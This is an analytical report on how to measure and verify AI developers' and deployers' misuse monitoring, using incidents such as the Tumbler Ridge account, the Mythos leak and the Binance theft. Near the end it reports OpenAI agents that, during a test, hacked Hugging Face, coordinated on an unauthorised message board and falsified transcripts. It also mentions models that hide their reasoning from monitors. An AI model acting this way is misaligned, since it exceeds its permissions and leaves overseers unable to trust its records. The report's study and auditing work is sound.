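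The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of misuse. The person in Bangladesh adds 29 to the total, while a spy who uses one account to steal records from a dozen ministries adds one. Banning a stolen account raises the total even though its owner did nothing wrong. The total also rises each time a banned user returns under another name and is banned again, although monitoring failed to keep that person out.

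Data from victims would be more informative. Google's threat researchers draw on investigations by Mandiant, the company's incident response business, at organisations that attackers have broken into. These investigations can reveal harm that nobody detected in a model's logs. A later edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. If several developers shared such evidence, they could check whether a group they had banned was still attacking people. But investigators can't always tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

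Influence operations show how hard it is to tell whether monitoring reduces harm. Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement, and in several cases the company stopped an operation before it had an audience. But Anthropic also observes that influence operations often fail on their own. Banning an operation that would have attracted only 50 readers prevents little harm. The widest reach came from state media, which already had radio and television channels.

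### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to alert the police. They banned the account but did not alert the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the threshold for a referral.

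OpenAI recorded, detected and reviewed the account's activity, so the failure was in its response. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT, but if the danger is what they may do offline, with or without a model, the useful response is to warn someone who can intervene. OpenAI has since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new rules.

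OpenAI also failed to detect the attacker's second account until the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who came back. It then gave that account to the police. The letter leaves out when the attacker opened the second account and how they used it, so it is hard to know what OpenAI could have learned from finding it sooner.

A referral might not have prevented the killings, because the police might not have found grounds to act. With a much lower threshold, the police would also receive reports about many people who are angry, ill or writing fiction and would never hurt anyone. But OpenAI's revised view suggests that the old threshold was too strict.

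Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia filed a lawsuit against OpenAI in California in September. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's conversations. Without them, the public can't tell whether the reviewers missed an obvious warning or made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly.

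A company can therefore have the staff and software to monitor well and still respond badly because of the rule its staff follow. A developer that asks a bank whether it can suspend an employee's access should also ask whom the bank would call if the employee seemed about to hurt someone.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The leak of Claude Mythos Preview through an Anthropic contractor was a different kind of failure. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group in a private Discord channel guessed the model's web address and gained access on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune adds that the group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

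Much of this comes from press reports. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group said to have gained access reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but it had used it continuously since the release and still had access when the story came out in late April.

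Access control, which is separate from monitoring, failed first. Once the group was inside, detection most likely failed too. If the reports are right, people Anthropic had never approved used one of its most restricted models for days or weeks without anyone cutting them off. Either the contractor's environment did not record who was using the model, or nobody noticed that the users were unauthorized. It is unclear from the published facts which of these happened.

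The group's restraint was lucky, because others with worse intentions have tried harder. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking hacker broke into an AI vendor's testing system and stole its keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The hacker tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but failed to reach it.

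Each approved organisation adds staff, suppliers and credentials that a thief can target. A developer that admits a bank to a trusted-access program should therefore review both the bank and its contractors. It should hold its own contractors to the same standard, because even perfect monitoring by a customer could not have stopped this leak.

### The Binance theft

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026 after attackers used one of its own AI tools against it. The case is useful because Binance was clearly capable of some monitoring. Constantin (2026) relates the company's own account in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

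The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that someone had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords. By then, the attackers had learned what he worked on and with whom. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, interviewed him several times and persuaded him to download a coding test that contained malware.

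On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments. They emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency within four minutes, then moved on to others. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

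Binance's detection worked in June, but its response dealt only with the infected computer and did not stop the attackers from using what they had learned about the engineer's colleagues. The most costly failure was probably in detection between October 20 and 29, when Binance had nine days to notice that someone had misused its AI tool to reach the people who built its wallets. An alert in that period could have prevented the whole theft. On the day of the theft, the response was too slow. No analyst could reasonably have stopped withdrawals that took four minutes, but four hours was enough time for a person to do so.

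The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked tool was the only new element of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, better monitoring of the tool would have addressed one of many steps. That step was important, however, and only Binance could have known that attackers had hijacked the engineer's computer, or that he had no reason to touch the other two developers' systems.

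The company also said it had stopped 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea that year, before a theft that the FBI attributes to North Korean hackers. North Korea denies involvement. An applicant with that record could look very strong on a questionnaire about monitoring. A developer would learn more by asking how quickly the applicant could cut off a hijacked agent and watching it try to do so in a test.

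### Detection rates and false alarms

Controlled tests can answer some questions that threat reports can't, because the researchers know in advance how much misuse their sample contains. In early 2025, Anthropic tested automated filters that check what people send to a model and what it writes back. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. If the same increase applied to every request at a bank that makes a million a day, the bank would see about 3,800 extra refusals daily.

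Those filters checked each request separately. In the same year, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested a monitor that reads a series of requests together, to catch harmful projects that a user has divided into harmless-looking parts. It stopped 93% of them. This supports the argument for looking beyond single requests, but the test was easier than monitoring by a developer would be, because the related requests were already grouped together. A developer that wants to link sessions weeks apart, or accounts at different companies, first has to find the connected requests among millions of unrelated ones.

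A high detection rate is also of limited use without a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 10,000 employees at a bank use a model, and five of them misuse it in a given month. A monitor that catches 93% of misusers would find nearly all five. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it produces about 100 false alarms, and only about one alert in 22 is real. If it wrongly flags 0.1%, it produces about ten, and roughly one alert in three is real. With the lower rate, the bank needs far fewer analysts, and they are less likely to start ignoring alerts.

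Developers could measure both rates for their new systems without waiting for a real attack by asking a few willing customers to let testers act out agreed scenarios on real accounts, among the staff's normal work. The developer would then run per-request and cross-session monitoring on the same traffic, without telling the analysts which accounts belong to testers. The results would show how much extra misuse cross-session monitoring finds, how many innocent employees it flags, and how long the bank takes to respond. The test would still miss methods the testers hadn't thought of, so the measured detection rate would probably be too high.

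### Comparing vetted and unvetted customers

The case for conditional access depends partly on whether vetted customers misuse models less than unvetted ones. Threat reports can't establish this because they cover only selected, notable cases and don't include the number of customers in either group who behaved well.

Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse described in Anthropic's September report involved the Fable or Mythos models. This is weak evidence for vetting. Anthropic restricted Mythos to approved organisations, but anyone could use Fable, and its record in the report is almost as clean. Fable's safeguards are a better explanation for its record, and Anthropic points to safeguards too. Both models were also new, so attackers had less time to use them, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

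A simple comparison of misuse rates between vetted and unvetted users would be misleading. A vetted security team asks for exploits as part of its job, so its requests look more alarming than a teacher's. The developer may also watch the team more closely and therefore find more misuse. On the other hand, criminals who expect to fail an identity check won't apply, which makes the vetted group look safer even if the check never catches anyone. This deterrence reduces misuse of the restricted model, but it reduces total harm only if those criminals don't do the same damage with something else.

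In a fair study, the developer would randomly assign ordinary customers who want a moderately sensitive capability to either full vetting or a basic check before they get access. Both groups would have the same model, safeguards and monitoring. The study would need to include applicants who drop out or fail the vetting, because vetting is partly meant to keep them out. Reviewers who didn't know which group a customer belonged to would judge the flagged cases and a random sample of unflagged ones. Other developers could report whether applicants who dropped out or failed turned up on their services.

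A randomized study of vetting would have to be large. If one unvetted account in 1,000 misused the model and vetting halved that rate, the developer would need about 47,000 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trusted-access program with a few thousand members is far too small. Random assignment would also be irresponsible for the most dangerous capabilities, because a single mistaken approval could cause great harm.

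For those capabilities, a developer could compare how applicants who narrowly passed its vetting and those who narrowly failed used the ordinary model. This would help show whether the vetting identifies people who are more likely to misuse AI, but not what the rejected applicants would have done with the stronger model.

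## Estimating how much harm monitoring prevents

Until developers run such studies, they have to estimate the harm that monitoring prevents from controlled tests and expert judgement. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm sets a limit on the expected extra harm per year and has to show that the model, with its safeguards, stays below that limit.

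### From safeguards to expected harm

The developer starts with a world in which nobody has the model. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they are willing to work on it, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a successful attack does. The developer then tests a version of the model that refuses no requests, to estimate how much faster people would succeed with it. The increase in a person's chance of causing harm is called uplift.

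The next step is to test the safeguards. A red team, people paid to get around the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past identity checks and open a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time to the red team's total each time a red team member would have lost an account.

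In this calculation, safeguards reduce harm by causing delay. Suppose a novice would need ten weeks and 40 requests with the unrestricted model, and getting those 40 answers past the safeguards takes another six weeks. The novice now needs 16 weeks to reach the chance of success they would have had after ten, and many people will have given up by then. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

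Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The uplift from releasing the model is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model. If the uplift is above the limit, the developer doesn't release the model. If it rises towards the limit after release, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

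Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily but checked it with a simulation. They assumed that someone finds a jailbreak that works on every request and that the developer can't fix it. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so one month was soon enough. They acknowledge that one month would be too slow if someone could cause the harm within days.

The calculation depends on six assumptions:

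- A successful attempt takes at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- People make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from any more.

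Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, but say a developer can compensate by choosing cautious numbers. The second assumption seems especially doubtful, because a cheap and capable model may tempt more people to try. The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, which excludes groups such as the spies who used Claude Code in 2025.

Their wider argument also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does after release. In 2025, they could point out that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That point is harder to rely on now that insiders describe unreleased models that hide their reasoning from monitors.

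*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) later refined parts of this method by dividing uplift into a higher chance that each attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to hit bigger and better-defended targets. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts and the damage fixed, so they capture only the higher chance of success. A criminal who can attack ten companies in the time one used to take may do ten times the damage, even if each attack is no more likely to work.

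*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses both a model's abilities and the conditions of its release to estimate expected harm. Under this approach, the same model could be acceptable for vetted customers but too dangerous for everyone else. The estimates need good data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers how to get it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It draws on developers' safety policies, which largely require uplift studies to use non-experts and to find an effect that is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

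### Detection and response in an invented example

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on detection and response. Suppose 20 people attempt a certain attack each year. If 2% of attempts succeed without the model and 6% succeed with it, unmonitored access raises the number of successful attacks from 0.4 to 1.2 a year, an increase of 0.8.

Suppose that monitoring detects 70% of attempts and someone acts in time in 80% of those cases. Monitoring then interrupts 56% of attempts (0.7 × 0.8). If the people it interrupts carry on without the model, their chance of success falls back to 2%, and the model adds about 0.35 events a year instead of 0.8. If they give up or the police arrest them, the model adds only about 0.13. But someone who opens a new account and continues undetected has a 6% chance again, so both estimates are too optimistic if bans are easy to evade.

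Response matters as much as detection in this calculation, which multiplies the two. If either is halved, monitoring stops only 28% of attempts and the model adds about 0.58 events a year.

Suppose a bank's analysts work from nine to five on weekdays and alerts arrive evenly throughout the week. Suppose also that an attack finishes five hours after the first alert, about as long as the fastest Zero Energy run took. The analysts can respond in time only if the alert arrives between 4 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a weekday, which is 65 of the week's 168 hours, or 39%. If monitoring detects 70% of attacks, the bank stops 27% of them. Perfect detection would raise this to only 39%, whereas keeping an analyst on duty at all times would raise it to 70%.

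If the attack took two months, the analysts' working hours would hardly matter. The same team could therefore be adequate against a biological threat that takes months to prepare but inadequate against hacking. To judge a customer's monitoring, a developer has to know which kind of misuse it is worried about.

### How many alerts there are to review

Analysts also respond late if they have too many alerts. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. In a month, its software detects 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That produces 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, or 10,089 in total, so about one in 112 is real. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the service needs about 30 full-time analysts.

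At the same rates, a trusted-access program with 5,000 accounts produces about 50 alerts a month, which one analyst can review in about three days. The smaller pool makes careful review feasible, but it doesn't make each alert more likely to be correct. On average, the analyst would see a correct alert about once every two months.

Good vetting makes each alert even less likely to be correct. If vetting keeps out half the malicious applicants, the number of false alarms barely changes, and only about one alert in 223 identifies actual misuse. The vetting is still worthwhile because there is less misuse.

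Reducing false alarms would help more. If the bank used its knowledge of its own staff to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about one in 12 alerts would be real.

### When attackers have an open-weight alternative

The example has so far assumed that someone who loses access to the model has no other AI to use. This is unrealistic, because an attacker can run an open-weight model privately, where nobody can ban them.

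Suppose that an open-weight model already gives the same 20 people a 5% chance of success. The table shows the number of successful attacks per year with and without this alternative:

| Access to the stronger model | No open-weight alternative | Open-weight model gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Denied to everyone | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Monitored access | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Unmonitored access | 1.20 | 1.20 |

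With the alternative available, denying access prevents only 0.2 events a year compared with unmonitored access. Monitored access adds about 0.09 events a year compared with denial. Monitoring also prevents fewer events, about 0.11 a year in the second column compared with about 0.45 in the first, because people it stops can switch to something nearly as good. A developer therefore has the most reason to be strict about a customer's monitoring when the developer's model is far more capable than anything an attacker could download.

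The developer also has to consider the attacks that defenders use the model to prevent. For monitored access to do no more harm than denying access, defenders would have to prevent about 47% of the successful attacks in the first column, but only about 8% in the second.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Current estimates mostly put open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models' scores on a general index of ability and looked up when a public closed model had first matched them. The research group Epoch AI averaged the gap over the first months of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a separate estimate of hacking ability for the same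 group. The AI Security Institute (AISI) made another in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best from the US | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
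| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The evaluators disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, but *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model trailed by about six months overall and only about four in cyber.

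A gap of a few months can still make a large difference to what an attacker can do. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer released the weights. They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The strongest closed models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 didn't do so for any.

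In the same tests, Kimi K3 completed an attack on AISI's earlier, easier test network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker who can retry cheaply may not mind the lower success rate. AISI estimated that a long run on this network cost about $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

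Open-weight models are already good enough for some attacks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Withholding a stronger model wouldn't prevent this kind of attack, though giving it to defenders might help them ship fixes sooner.

These estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer's unreleased model is far ahead of its public ones, withholding it could delay attackers longer than the table's estimates.

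### How much AI helps people in biology

The cyber figures come mostly from tests of models working alone, so they don't directly measure how much a model helps a person. In biology, researchers have tested people as well. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks representing the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

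The AI group could use models from summer 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. The group also got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks. The models ran without the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous biology requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Too few people in either group succeeded to tell whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

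The AI group did get further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the tripling in the invented example, from 2% to 6%, is probably more help than these models gave novices in a laboratory.

Similar models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The study had only 57 participants, and answering a question is much easier than keeping cells alive for weeks.

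Practical skill may not fully explain the difference. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice held people back, repeating the trial with today's models could show a larger effect. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence that current models are safe to release without biology safeguards.

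A larger effect in the laboratory would not raise the risk of a disaster by the same proportion, because an attacker also needs materials, money and a willingness to kill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This judgement is hard to check because such outbreaks are very rare.

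The gap in biology capability between open-weight and closed models is also unclear. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A developer that withholds a biology capability can't be sure how much help attackers can already get elsewhere.

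### Why one terrible event can justify denial

Whether a small number of extra events is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. In the example with an open-weight alternative, monitored access adds about 0.09 events a year. If each event is a $10 million theft, the expected cost is about $0.9 million a year, and better defences could easily be worth that much. If each is an outbreak that kills a million people, expected deaths are about 90,000 a year. Even if access added only a one in 10,000 chance of such an outbreak each year, expected deaths would be 100 a year.

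After a theft, the victim can sometimes recover the money, and the developer can find out what its monitoring missed. But once an attacker has started an outbreak, banning their account doesn't help. The developer also can't tell from experience whether its monitoring would stop such an attack, because if no catastrophe has happened, the monitoring may be excellent or nobody may have seriously tried to cause one.

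Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make when someone can cause serious harm with only a few requests. They leave open the problem of harms that happen too quickly for a response. Under their rules, a developer that can't show the risk is below its limit doesn't release the model, though they don't argue for denying access in general.

This argument can go too far, because people can imagine almost any powerful tool causing a catastrophe. Denying access may also lead to deaths if the model would have helped scientists develop a vaccine. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The case for denying access is strongest when tests show that the model would help an attacker much more than anything they could download, and when the harm would be too fast or too permanent for a response to matter. If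 an open-weight model already offers the same help, denying access would not prevent even a severe harm.

Even for the most dangerous capabilities, a developer might make an exception for a government vaccine laboratory. If only a dozen known scientists can use the model, there will be far fewer attempts at misuse than if thousands of people can. The laboratory would still need to monitor its staff, but the decision would depend more on how many people could use the model and how well the laboratory protected it from theft than on that monitoring.

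## Verifying that a deployer monitors as it says

Any estimate of the harm that monitoring prevents depends on how often a deployer detects misuse and how quickly it acts. A bank applying for a restricted model can claim impressive figures for both, but the developer has little reason to believe them without evidence of what the bank's systems and staff actually do. Parts of TD Bank's failed anti-money-laundering program, for example, looked adequate on paper.

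### Four claims and the evidence for them

A bank that says it monitors its use of a model is claiming that its logs cover all the relevant traffic, its systems detect misuse, its analysts review alerts promptly, and someone then cuts off the user's access. No single kind of evidence can establish all four claims.

| Evidence | Claims it bears on | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
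| Policies and security certificates | All four | The bank designed controls and uses some of them | Whether the controls catch misuse of an AI model |
| Log samples | Coverage, review | The bank keeps records and analysts write up alerts | Traffic that never reached the log |
| Planted test cases | Detection | How often monitoring catches cases like those planted | How it copes with methods the testers didn't think of |
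| Timed drills | Review, cut-off | How long a response takes | Whether the bank would act against someone important |
| Remote attestation | Coverage, detection | The approved monitoring software is running | Whether all traffic passes through it |
| Incident reports | All four | How the bank handled misuse it found | Misuse it never noticed |

GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which US federal agencies follow, distinguishes between designing a control, putting it in place and achieving its objective. A deployer's written monitoring policy shows only that it designed a control. Many US companies offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses their security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is better evidence because it also covers whether the controls worked over several months, but the company chooses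 which systems the report covers and may leave out its AI logs.

An auditor can check whether the bank logs every request by comparing its logs with the developer's bills, without reading any of the text. If the developer billed for 1,000,000 requests on Tuesday and the bank's log contains 940,000, then 60,000 went unrecorded. The comparison won't reveal an employee who uses a personal account or another company's model, though the bank's network records might.

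Remote attestation can show that the bank hasn't replaced the approved monitoring software with a version that raises fewer alerts. But the bank could still route some requests around the software or leave the alerts unread.

Incident reports are valuable because they concern real misuse, but they are hard to interpret. A bank with nothing to report may have had no misuse or may have missed all of it. The developer can learn more from how each incident was discovered. If clients or the police found most of them, the bank's own detection is probably weak.

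### Sixty planted cases

The most direct test of detection is to plant misuse and see whether the monitoring catches it. Suppose testers hide 60 cases in a bank's ordinary traffic and the monitoring flags every one. That result could be luck, since a system that misses 5% of such cases would still catch all 60 about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

The usual way to allow for luck is to find the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound:

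1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

When no cases are missed, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases, which gives 5% for 60 cases. If the monitoring had missed one of the 60, the upper bound would be nearly 8%. To bring the bound below 1%, the testers would need 299 cases without a miss.

This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the misuse the bank will face. If the testers wrote ten scenarios and reworded each one six times, the monitoring might catch all six versions for the same reason. The result would then be closer to ten successes out of ten, which gives an upper bound of about 26%. The bound also applies only to misuse that resembles the planted cases. Monitoring that catches every crude request for malware may still miss an attacker who spreads innocent-looking questions over three weeks. Testers should include cases modelled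 on real operations, such as the theft of a customer's key or an attack divided into small tasks.

The testers also need to count false alarms over the same period, because a monitor that flagged every request would catch all 60 cases. They should plant the cases in employees' existing accounts, since an account with no history could reveal the test.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, is sceptical of the current enthusiasm for auditing AI companies. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove. She is mainly concerned that people could lose control of AI, a risk for which no settled measurements exist. Claims about a deployer's monitoring are easier to test. For example, if a bank falsely says that it suspends misused accounts within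 an hour, a tester can disprove the claim in an afternoon.

### Timing the response

Testers can send a suspicious request from a test account and measure how long the bank takes to block the account. That time includes detection, review and cut-off, so they should also record when the alert appeared and when an analyst opened it. Otherwise, the bank won't know which stage was slow.

The drills should happen at random times. A team that works only office hours covers 40 of the week's 168 hours, but it could look excellent if the bank chose when to hold the drill. Three drills at random times would all fall within office hours only about one time in 74.

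After the bank says it has suspended the account, the testers should try to keep using it, because the bank may have disabled the employee's password but left an API key active or an agent running. For hacking, a reasonable target for cutting off access is well under five hours, since the fastest attack in the Zero Energy test took little more than that.

A drill is less informative about whether the bank is willing to act. Its analysts may quickly suspend a junior employee but hesitate to suspend the head of trading, and a company that sells a product built on the model may hesitate to suspend its largest client. Testers can partly address this by planting some of the misuse in the account of an apparently senior employee or valuable client. Staff must then decide whether to block someone who seems important, though executives might still overrule them in a real case.

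### Checking logs that the customer keeps

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer arrangements can leave the logs in the bank's own cloud account. An outside auditor then has to ask the bank for every record, and the bank could first delete entries that reflect badly on it. The bank may also be legally barred from showing the logged text to outsiders.

Planted cases avoid much of this problem because the testers wrote the requests themselves. After the test, the auditor can give the bank the times of the requests and ask for the matching alerts. Neither side needs to look at a client's data.

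For real alerts, the auditor can start by checking when the system raised each one, when an analyst opened and closed it, and what the analyst decided. If an analyst closed 40 complicated alerts in ten seconds each, the auditor has good reason to doubt that anyone read them.

Someone has to read the conversations to judge whether the analysts made the right decisions. The auditor could choose a random sample for the bank's internal audit department to review without seeing the analysts' decisions, and the department would report only how often it disagreed with them. Because the department's staff may be reluctant to embarrass their employer, an outside auditor could read a few cases on the bank's premises after the bank removes names and client details.

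Each night, the bank can send the auditor a hash of that day's log (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and keep the log itself. Months later, the auditor can use the hash to check that the log hasn't changed. But the hash can't show that the log was complete or accurate when the bank made it, so the auditor would still need to compare the log with the developer's bills.

The auditor also has to separate the bank's failures from the developer's. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software searches the logs and raises the flags. If the software misses a planted case, the bank's analysts have nothing to review, and other customers may have the same problem. If it flags the case and nobody responds, the bank has failed. If Anthropic ran these tests, it would be partly testing itself, which is a reason to have someone else run them and report both whether the software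 flagged each case and whether the bank responded.

An auditor who visits one bank can't test whether the developer would detect an attacker who uses accounts at ten companies. That test would require splitting one planted operation among several customers who had agreed to take part.

### What METR learned from OpenAI's logs

The best-documented case of outsiders examining a large set of AI logs concerns how models behaved more than how customers misused them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

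OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

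The investigators had trouble getting complete records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor at a bank could likewise choose random changes to the bank's files and look for the model request behind each one.

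Some of the records were also false. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and they did this at least once in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot. The investigators saw no sign that agents had erased logs afterwards, but couldn't rule it out. A later entry in METR's *Updates* argues that companies should treat the tools that record AI activity as security-critical infrastructure. A bank should therefore make sure that its agents can't write to the logs of their own actions, because otherwise a hash might only preserve a false record.

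The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not be sure that the model hadn't lied to them. The auditor of a large deployer will probably need AI to read the logs too. Using a different developer's model would reduce the risk that the model hides what copies of itself did, but wouldn't prevent ordinary errors.

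METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI therefore supplied the tool and funded the work while also being its subject. A test with planted cases should be much cheaper. The 60 cases would cost $48,000 if each took four hours to prepare and run, at $200 an hour. A bank could afford that, but many small companies could not.

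### Who checks the developers

A deployer often relies on the developer's software to raise alerts, so it also needs to know whether that software works. METR has tested systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. Another METR employee and a Redwood researcher did the same at OpenAI, and METR published those results in October. METR says both tests found several new vulnerabilities. A similar test of the software that monitors customers would be more relevant to access decisions.

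Outside evaluators have gained more access since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access like an employee's. Anthropic said it would rather give evaluators sensitive information and have them publish their conclusions than release all of it to the public. It also said evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

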